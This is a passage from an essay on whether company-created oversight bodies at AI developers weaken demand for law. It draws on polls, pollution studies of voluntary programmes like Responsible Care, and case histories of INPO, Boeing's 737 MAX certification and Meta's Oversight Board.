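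There is little evidence that trust in AI companies lowers support for regulation, though critics often suppose that oversight bodies weaken demand for law by building such trust. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the effect of trust in industry depended on whether the analysis also included perceived risk. Oversight bodies may be more likely to affect opinion by changing perceived risk, because in the seven-country study people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. A body that made the technology seem safer could lower demand for law without increasing trust in the company.

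A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell some respondents about the Trust or the SSC, varying what they say about how many developers have such a body and whether it has ever delayed a model. They could then ask about two specific bills, one that copies the company's arrangement and one that goes well beyond it.

### What the experiments predict for AI

Few developers have an embedded oversight body, so the industry is far from the full participation at which Malhotra and colleagues saw their strongest effects.

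An example with invented numbers illustrates how small the effect might be. Suppose oversight bodies at all five leading developers would cut support for strict AI law by 10 percentage points among people who knew about them. Only two of the five have one. If the effect appears only when nearly all the companies have such a body, support does not change. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of companies that have one, support falls by 4 points among people who know about the bodies, or by 0.8 points across the whole public if one person in five knows.

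This estimate could be too low because it assumes people know how many companies take part. Respondents in an experiment read that figure on the screen, but a newspaper reader who learns that "AI companies" have independent safety boards may assume that they all do. In that case, two bodies could have nearly the same effect as five. Officials and campaigners who follow the industry are less likely to make that mistake, and they have more influence over a bill.

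*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed the same set of voluntary commitments in 2023. A non-binding promise shared by many of the best-known companies looks much more like the modest programmes in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments than a trust at one company does. If voluntary action has weakened demand for AI law anywhere, these pledges are a likelier cause than the Trust or the SSC, and anyone studying the period would have to separate the effects of the pledges from those of the oversight bodies.

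### What the 2026 polls add

Demand for AI regulation in the United States is high and grew while both bodies existed. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, including majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%). Only 12% wanted less. In a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines.

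The research centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

These figures rule out the idea that oversight bodies have persuaded most Americans that law is unnecessary, but they don't show what opinion would have been without the bodies. The 66% might have been 67%, or 75%. Navigator Research's comparison with December 2025 doesn't help, because the Trust and the SSC already existed by then. An ordinary poll also couldn't detect an effect as small as the hypothetical 0.8 points in the example above. AP-NORC's margin of sampling error is 2.9 points either way.

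The word "regulation" also has a looser meaning in polls than in law, so some respondents who want more of it may have something other than law in mind. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Trust in independent experts might even help a company whose trustees seem to fit that description, although the trustees work within the company's structure and the question specified experts outside the industry.

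### Why opinion is a weak guide to legislation

Switzerland is again a useful example because its citizens can vote directly on a proposal. The initiative behind Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer's experiment would have made Swiss companies liable in Swiss courts for social and environmental damage abroad. *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* reports that early polls pointed to landslide support. In November 2020, 50.7% voted yes, according to *No liability regulations for Swiss multinationals* (Peter, 2021). The proposal still failed because a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons, and only nine of the 26 were in favour. A hard campaign and this voting rule kept a proposal with a large majority in early polls from becoming law, even though no legislature could simply ignore the result.

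American voters have less direct influence over Congress, and AI is rarely the issue that decides their vote. Navigator Research found that the share who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A lawmaker can disappoint a two-thirds majority on AI at little risk if most of those voters are thinking about prices. Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to reward, since 39% told AP-NORC that neither could be trusted to do a good job on it.

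Survey experiments also leave out most of politics. Kolcava hid the button to the next page for 15 seconds so that people would read the description of the companies' efforts, and asked for their views soon afterwards. Few voters will pay that much attention to Anthropic's trustees, and those who do will also hear from opponents. Officials answering a questionnaire are not under pressure from lobbyists or party leaders as they respond.

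Shifts in public opinion don't automatically change policy, and Kolcava concludes that organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, is a more dependable check on companies than broad shifts in opinion. For AI, Malhotra and colleagues' result for activists may therefore matter more than their result for voters. A bill can survive a small drop in public support, but it is at serious risk of failing if its campaigners decide that the companies have done enough.

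## Statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries

When voluntary measures help to prevent a law from passing, its absence matters less if those measures protect people well. Pollution records can sometimes show whether they do, which opinion surveys can't. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987, and researchers have used those reports to check whether companies that promised to regulate themselves became cleaner than companies that made no such promise.

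### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. Suppose that companies outside a programme cut their pollution by 6% in a year. One company joins while it is already replacing old equipment, and cuts its pollution by 10%, as it would have done anyway. A simple comparison with the outsiders would wrongly suggest that the programme was responsible for four percentage points of that cut. Another company joins because its neighbours are threatening to sue. It would have cut its pollution by 2% on its own, but advice from other members helps it reach 5%. That is still less than the outsiders' 6%, so the same comparison would miss the programme's benefit.

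This selection problem can make a programme look more or less effective than it is, and nobody can tell in advance which. The studies below disagree mostly because they deal with it differently.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The trade association for American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which included more than 100 management practices. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes told companies what procedures and staff to have, but each company set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check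 the grades.

In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit:

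relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Large companies and well-known ones also joined more often, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly reduction in toxic emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

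The first of their two methods controlled for differences they could measure, such as size and past pollution. To account for differences they couldn't measure, they also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and found that membership had no statistically significant effect. This second test is fairly weak because few companies changed status (there were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996). The evidence that members did worse is therefore shaky, but neither method produced any evidence that they did better. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully report large reductions under Responsible Care even if the programme caused none of them.

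### Why poor performers join

A company with a bad record benefits more from membership than a company with a good one, because it is more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections and can point to the programme as proof that it follows accepted practice. If nobody checks its conduct, it can join without changing much. The programme then tends to attract companies with bad records, which economists call adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises when a company feels safer from criticism after joining and puts less effort into reducing pollution.

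King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once all the companies adopt the same codes, the careful and the careless look alike. This hides poor performance only while outsiders cannot measure it themselves, so King and Lenox propose penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a government regulator behind it.

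Adverse selection did not get steadily worse, although the theory might imply that it would. King and Lenox found no surge of heavily polluting companies joining the programme after 1990 and no sign that cleaner ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, also studied Responsible Care, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instruments, which are circumstances that push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. A company joins as a whole, so conditions at its other plants can serve as instruments. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical about a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find membership more attractive, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member even though nothing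 has changed in Louisiana. For companies with only one plant, they used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme began.

"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" found that membership of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

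That figure depends on the details of the method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members appeared roughly 24% dirtier than non-members. Correcting for selection reduced the gap to about 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the remaining gap could have been chance. Most of the apparent harm in the draft therefore came from the kind of company that joined. The two versions differ on whether the programme made pollution worse, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average. In the draft, the programme clearly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants, mostly ones that had been very dirty.

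The instruments could also fail if cleaning up the New Jersey plant teaches Dow how to clean up the Louisiana one more cheaply, because conditions in New Jersey would then affect pollution in Louisiana directly. The researchers' statistical checks found no such problem, but they cannot rule one out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest two ways a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution, but they tested neither. Companies may treat membership as a substitute for expensive emission cuts, or regulators may watch members less closely. In the second case, self-regulation would displace external regulation by weakening enforcement.

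The programme also covered safety, and the results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. As an instrument for membership, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which can push a company to join but should not affect accidents at its plants. One possible reason for the difference is that the programme was a response to Bhopal, so managers may have taken its safety codes more seriously than its pollution code. A serious accident also costs a company far more than a slow leak of solvent. AI oversight bodies are mostly meant to prevent accidents and misuse, so this is the most encouraging finding in the Responsible Care research for their supporters.

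All these results predate the programme's requirement for outside certification, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that some researchers think other voluntary programmes reduce pollution quite effectively, while some think they do nothing or make it worse.

### What law does to a promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when organisations that promise to police themselves actually do so. They used data on American industrial sites subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

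Surveillance and explicit threats had opposite effects, although both are forms of legal pressure. A plausible explanation is that a company facing a specific threat promises whatever will end the threat, while a company that volunteers is more likely to intend to keep its promise. Surveillance would then help by making neglect easier to discover and by assuring the company that its rivals can't do less without being caught. But regulators don't choose at random which sites to watch or threaten, so the sites may have differed in other ways too.

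In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective voluntary programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. This seems to conflict with the result on threats, but both can hold if a general threat of regulation makes companies across an industry keep their promises, while a specific threat against one company leads it to make an insincere promise. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid also holds severe penalties in reserve while persuasion works. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

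OpenAI made its commitments about the SSC while two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring, whereas Anthropic set up the Trust without comparable legal pressure. Short and Toffel's evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic's promise is more sincere. But they also found that companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them closely, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faces inspections like those of factories under the Clean Air Act.

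### Early and late joiners

Electricity companies provide evidence on whether the timing of a promise matters. The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the industry's trade associations to limit greenhouse gases. It began in 1995, when the Clinton administration had been considering tradable limits on emissions. The programme set no limits and had no penalties, and companies could leave at any time.

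Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large electricity companies until a voluntary environmental programme ended in 2000. Of these, 62 joined the programme at its opening ceremony, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The researchers estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or never, based on its size, politics, visibility and past investment. They then used those probabilities, instead of the companies' actual decisions, to explain carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

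Early joiners cut their emissions by 14.1% relative to companies outside the programme. Across all members, the relative cut was 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. Before the programme started, late joiners had invested less in pollution control than early joiners or companies that never joined. Some may have joined to avoid embarrassment. Nine months after the programme's opening ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

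The 14.1% may include some reductions that the programme did not cause. The method assumes that political pressure affected emissions only by making companies join, which is doubtful because a company in a state with strict environmental politics might have cut its emissions anyway. The estimate for late joiners is imprecise because there were few of them.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho ask why early joiners tolerated members that did nothing, and suggest that high membership was valuable in itself. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced demand for legislation most when every company took part, which may explain that value. A member that does nothing to cut emissions may therefore still help a programme reduce demand for legislation.

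### Effects on legislation

These studies measured toxic emissions, accidents, compliance and carbon dioxide, not whether self-regulation changed later legislation. Their method, comparing members with non-members, could not have detected such a change, because a national law binds both groups. A researcher would have to compare states or countries that had a voluntary programme with similar ones that did not. But that comparison could mislead, since governments may well adopt such programmes because they already dislike regulation.

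The Climate Challenge does provide good evidence of motive. The Department of Energy wrote on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Companies also tended to join early where the political threat was greater, as measured by the environmental voting scores, out of 100, of their state's members of Congress. A score ten points higher raised the odds that a company joined early instead of late by about 21%, other things being equal. This evidence fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, but it does not show that a law would have passed without the programme.

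Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe an open exchange in Germany. In 1995, the country's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. This is closer to direct evidence of displacement than any of the statistical results, but it is a single bargain that the government entered knowingly.

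### From chemical plants to AI companies

Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution partly because the trade association had little power over its members. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the board, and the SSC can halt a release, so both formally have the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. The results from the chemical industry therefore apply most directly to an oversight body that never uses its powers, or whose members cannot find out when to use them.

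Selection is a worse problem for AI than for chemicals. King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies, but only a few develop frontier AI models. If Anthropic turns out to have a better safety record than its rivals, the Trust may be the cause, or the founders' caution may explain both the record and the Trust. No statistical method can separate these explanations with so few companies. The electricity study gives some reason to expect more from the first companies to set up oversight bodies than from later imitators, although Anthropic and OpenAI did so separately, not through a common programme.

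Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Chemical plants report on the same substances every year, and researchers can weight each one by its toxicity. Even so, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that some of the production figures in these reports are close to useless, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers run different tests on different models, so a smoke screen should be easier to maintain in AI than it was in chemicals.

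On balance the studies favor the critics, but only on the charges of legitimation and weakness. Chemical companies had detailed codes, expert staff and better knowledge of their own plants than any inspector. Supporters claim these advantages, among others, for embedded bodies, but they were not enough to make members cleaner than non-members. Supporters can point to the results on accidents and on early joiners. The finding that companies keep their promises better under close surveillance supports the idea that self-regulation and law can complement each other, but it does not support a company body working without a regulator.

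## Case histories from nuclear power, aircraft certification and social media

Case histories can follow a single warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who ignored it, which statistical comparisons of companies inside and outside a scheme can't do. The three well-documented cases in this section differ in how much legal power backed the overseers. The American nuclear industry's inspectors work alongside a regulator that can close a plant, Boeing's certification staff used the regulator's own powers, and Meta's Oversight Board depends mostly on promises Meta made.

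These famous cases are a biased sample, because a body that quietly prevents an accident leaves historians little to write about. The three industries also differ in much more than law, so the cases cannot prove that legal backing explains why one body did better than another. No one knows what legislators would have done if a given body had never existed. Case histories are better at showing how oversight works or fails in practice, and whether a supposed effect is possible.

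### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The commentator Devanney points out that no statute required it, and the plants pay for it. INPO belongs to an industry, so it is not strictly an embedded oversight body, but King and Lenox used it as the strong scheme to contrast with Responsible Care.

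INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists four main programmes: regular inspections of each plant and the corporate offices that support it, accreditation of staff training, analysis of accidents and near misses, and direct assistance. An inspection team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and shares the grade with the company's chief executive but not with the public.

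The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies took these private grades seriously. An accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry, so every company had a reason to care how the worst one was run. At a yearly meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how each plant had scored, and the executives whose plants scored lowest had to face peers whose businesses they were putting at risk.

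Insurance also gives the companies a financial reason to support INPO. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. They also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, so if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, the owners of all other reactors must contribute. Devanney thinks the companies founded INPO when they realised this. The contribution alone seems too small to explain their reaction, since in 1979 the law capped it at $5 million per reactor, and the companies had far more to lose if public anger closed their plants.

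Peer pressure and insurance had little effect on the Philadelphia Electric Company. Rees recounts that INPO complained for years about the management of the company's Peach Bottom plant. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a damning account of its management, and the company's most senior executives soon left.

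Rees concludes that INPO depends on the commission, which he compares to a gorilla in the closet. Companies accept criticism from their peers partly because the alternative is an order from the government. Peach Bottom is evidence for the supporters' claim that insiders know more, since INPO had recognised the problem years earlier. But little changed until an agency with legal power acted, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict.

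INPO is also one of the clearest examples of displacement in any industry. In 1982 Congress told the commission to set requirements for training plant staff. In 1985 the commission put off writing binding rules and instead endorsed INPO's accreditation programme in a policy statement. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted something binding. The commission issued the rule in 1993. It had openly given INPO's programme as its reason for waiting, so there is little doubt that the programme caused the delay. The delay probably did only modest harm, because plants were already getting their training accredited and the eventual rule accepted accredited programmes as a way to comply.

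Much of INPO's work is secret. It gives the commission reports on accidents and near misses on condition that they stay confidential. In 1992 the same court let the commission withhold them from a Public Citizen project that had asked for copies. Braithwaite had defended this kind of confidentiality, but it requires citizens to trust both the inspectors and the regulator that reads their work.

INPO and the commission have become so close that they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submits to other countries under a nuclear safety treaty. This closeness helps the commission learn what the industry's inspectors know. It is also the kind of relationship in which Ayres and Braithwaite feared that regulators would be captured, and no public interest group takes part in it.

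Chief executives of INPO's member companies sit on its board, so the industry as a whole can dismiss INPO's leaders, but no single company can. An advisory council of 9 to 15 outsiders can only make recommendations. This arrangement protects inspectors from the managers they criticise, but it would protect them much less from a demand shared by most of the industry, such as cheaper inspections.

Safety did improve, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the plants' staff most of the credit for the industry's progress over 40 years. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earn more when their reactors keep running, so nobody can say how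 much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO and the commission both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

### Boeing employees with the regulator's powers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, but American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. AirInsight describes Boeing's "authorized representatives" as employees permitted to act for the FAA in checking that designs meet its requirements. The FAA used to appoint such employees itself, and they reported directly to it. From 2009, Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about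 45.

The argument for delegation was much like the one for embedded oversight bodies at AI companies. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than government staff could, and they could check a design without making the company wait. Unlike INPO's inspectors, they could also give approval on the government's behalf.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input and relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed less than five months later, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors that congressional investigators identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about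 design and performance, concealment, representatives with conflicting loyalties, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

In December 2015 one of the representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The investigators found several cases in which representatives did not pass important information to the FAA, including concerns they had raised within Boeing. The unit therefore enabled an insider to see the danger, but failed to get the warning to anyone with an independent duty to act on it.

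Boeing also held back the result of an internal simulator test. According to Business Jet Traveler, a company pilot in that test needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA or its customers, so an FAA official who wanted to question the four-second assumption did not have this evidence against it.

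The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers a 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, about undue pressure on the people doing this work. Of the representatives who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures do not show that pressure changed a particular decision about the MAX, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But a delegation system depends on its members speaking up, so it has a serious problem if more than a quarter of them are afraid to.

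The FAA could have made up for the unit's weakness, but its managers sometimes took Boeing's side. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the House finding that FAA management overruled its own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Claims Journal (2020) notes that the agency sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the unit, but only after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which is a reason to treat its judgments with some care, though the internal documents it uncovered need less.

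On 5 October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, a new statute took effect that encouraged more delegation and made it harder for the FAA to take work back. *The New York Times* reported a year later that Boeing had lobbied for those provisions. Having a trained, officially recognised unit inside the company probably made it easier to argue that the government need not do the work itself. This looks like displacement of enforcement, since the safety standards stayed in place while fewer public employees checked whether aircraft met them. But the FAA was also chronically short of staff and expertise, which encouraged delegation, and it might have struggled to do the checking without the unit.

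After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the position of the people who do it:

- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer selects for its unit, and assign its own advisers to support them.
- Members may contact FAA staff directly, and a manager who interferes with their work faces a civil penalty.
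- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

The third change closes the gap that had let Boeing keep the simulator result to itself. Together, the changes bring the unit closer to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. But Boeing still employs and pays the unit's members. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

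Boeing's managers could therefore end or damage an overseer's career while the FAA was relying on that person's judgment. The unit had stronger legal backing than INPO or Meta's board because it exercised public authority, but that did not help much while the FAA was reluctant to use its own authority.

### How Meta pays for its Oversight Board and what the board can order

Meta's Oversight Board is closer in form to the bodies at AI companies. People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove or keep a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, and the board selected its first cases in October 2020, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

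Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already given. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists commitments of $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta had to fund the first six years in advance, but it decides on later grants after reading the trust's reports on how well the board is operating. This protects members from losing this year's budget over an unpopular ruling, but gives them much less protection for a budget three years away.

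Oversight Board co-chair Paolo Carozza says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has committed enough money to keep the board running through 2028. But Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported in April 2026 that the total for 2028 was smaller than in earlier years, and that Meta had so far paid only half of it while the two sides discussed the board's future.

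Meta cannot fire members of its Oversight Board. They serve three-year terms, for at most nine years, and only the trustees can remove them early, for breaking the code of conduct. The bylaws forbid removing a member over a content decision. But Meta chooses the trustees, so it has indirect influence over membership. Boeing's representatives had no comparable protection from removal.

The Oversight Board has only narrow power to bind Meta. Its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) requires the company to carry out the board's ruling on each post unless doing so could break the law, and the bylaws set a deadline of seven days. The board's other proposals are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The board can't review private messages, WhatsApp content or Meta's advertising business, and it has no power over how the company's algorithms spread a post.

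In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company had to remove two deepfakes from Facebook, one of a councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations about Meta's rules (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The ruling was binding, but Meta was free to reject all the recommendations, even though they would affect far more people.

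No statute enforces even the Oversight Board rulings that Meta has promised to follow. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board's decisions technically bind no one and that it exists "at the whim of its creator". Contracts and trust law protect the board's money and its members' positions, but nothing in the charter lets a user go to court when Meta ignores a ruling. Meta's strongest reason to comply is that publicly breaking its promise would be embarrassing.

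### What Meta complied with, withheld and decided alone

That reason has been strong enough for individual posts. Meta reports that it has carried out all of the board's rulings, more than 200 by mid-2026. Most required little of the company, since each concerned one post or a few among billions. The most prominent ruling, in May 2021, required more. The board agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict Donald Trump's accounts after the January riot at the US Capitol, but found that an indefinite suspension had no basis in the company's rules. Facebook replaced it with a two-year suspension and published rules for similar cases.

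Estimates of how many Oversight Board recommendations Meta has adopted depend on who is counting and what they include. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, puts the share adopted in whole or part at roughly 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326 recommendations, but that figure includes those whose feasibility the company has only agreed to explore. Of the 89 recommendations in an appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025, 21 are listed as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as closed to further updates. A company can therefore truthfully claim a high acceptance rate while most of the current work remains unfinished.

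Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have changed practice. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), a report for Meta, credits the board with more specific notices to users whose posts the company removed after a government complaint. The share of affected people who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. Most countries had no law requiring such notices, so the board added a protection for users.

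The board has had limited access to information. Meta must supply the post, its history and the reason for the company's decision. The board can ask for more, but Meta can refuse if it decides that the information isn't reasonably required, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds. In the Trump case, Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether the design of its platform had amplified his posts. Later that year the board criticised the company for failing to mention a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The public learned the size of that system from a whistleblower's documents. In this case outsiders learned the extent of a problem before the board did, although one of the main arguments for such a body is that its members learn of problems first.

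In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, weakened its rules on hate speech and stopped searching proactively for many kinds of violation. Engadget reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg led the change himself after meeting President-elect Trump, and that Meta did not consult its Oversight Board. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the board's complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

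Meta broke no rule by leaving the board out, since it had never promised to consult the board before changing policy. The episode is strong evidence that a body can win nearly every case within its remit and still have no say over the decision that matters most. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* then reported that the board was already working on cases under the new rules. Meta later asked the board for advice on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, outside the United States. Advising on how to extend a policy is still much weaker oversight than being able to stop it.

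### The Digital Services Act and the board's European offshoot

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, two months after Meta's Oversight Board chose its first cases. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Online platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts and let them appeal. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties also apply to Meta's competitors, none of which has put itself under the board.

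*The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) treats the board and the Act as two responses to the same public distrust of how platforms moderate content. The Act passed after the board was created, which disproves the strongest version of the displacement claim, that a prominent body of this kind is enough to keep a legislature from acting. The Act might still have been stricter or come earlier without the board. The lack of a similar federal law in the United States is weak evidence of the board's influence, which would be hard to separate from two other factors. American platforms already had broad legal protection under a 1996 statute, and the constitution limits what Congress can order them to publish.

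The Act also gave work like the board's a new legal form by letting users in the EU take disputes with platforms to independent bodies certified by national regulators. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish media regulator certified in 2024. The board's trust paid to set it up, and Thomas Hughes, who had run the board's administration, became its chief executive. Meta had to agree to a change in the board's governing documents before the trust could fund the centre.

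| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Meta's charter, contracts and a trust | Certification under the Digital Services Act |
| Companies covered | Meta | Several, including Meta, TikTok and YouTube |
| Who can end its role | Meta, by not renewing its funding | The regulator, by withdrawing certification |
| Effect of a ruling | Meta has promised to obey it | Not binding, but the platform must engage in good faith |
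| Choice of cases | A small number that the board selects | Eligible disputes that users bring |

The board can order Meta to restore a post, which the dispute centre can't do. But the centre doesn't need Meta's goodwill to continue, and it serves ordinary users in a way the board could not with 200 rulings in more than five years. Here a company-made body and a statute complement each other, with the law providing coverage and permanence and the board's trust providing money and experience. Most of the help came from the law, though, since the centre could not have obtained its certified role without the Act and the EU could have passed the Act without the board.

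Bodies like this can also try to influence legislation directly. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) lists a white paper on protecting free expression in EU technology regulation among the board's work. A body whose purpose is to protect speech may well have good advice on that subject, but lawmakers who hear from it should remember that a company subject to the law funds the body.

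### The board's move into AI

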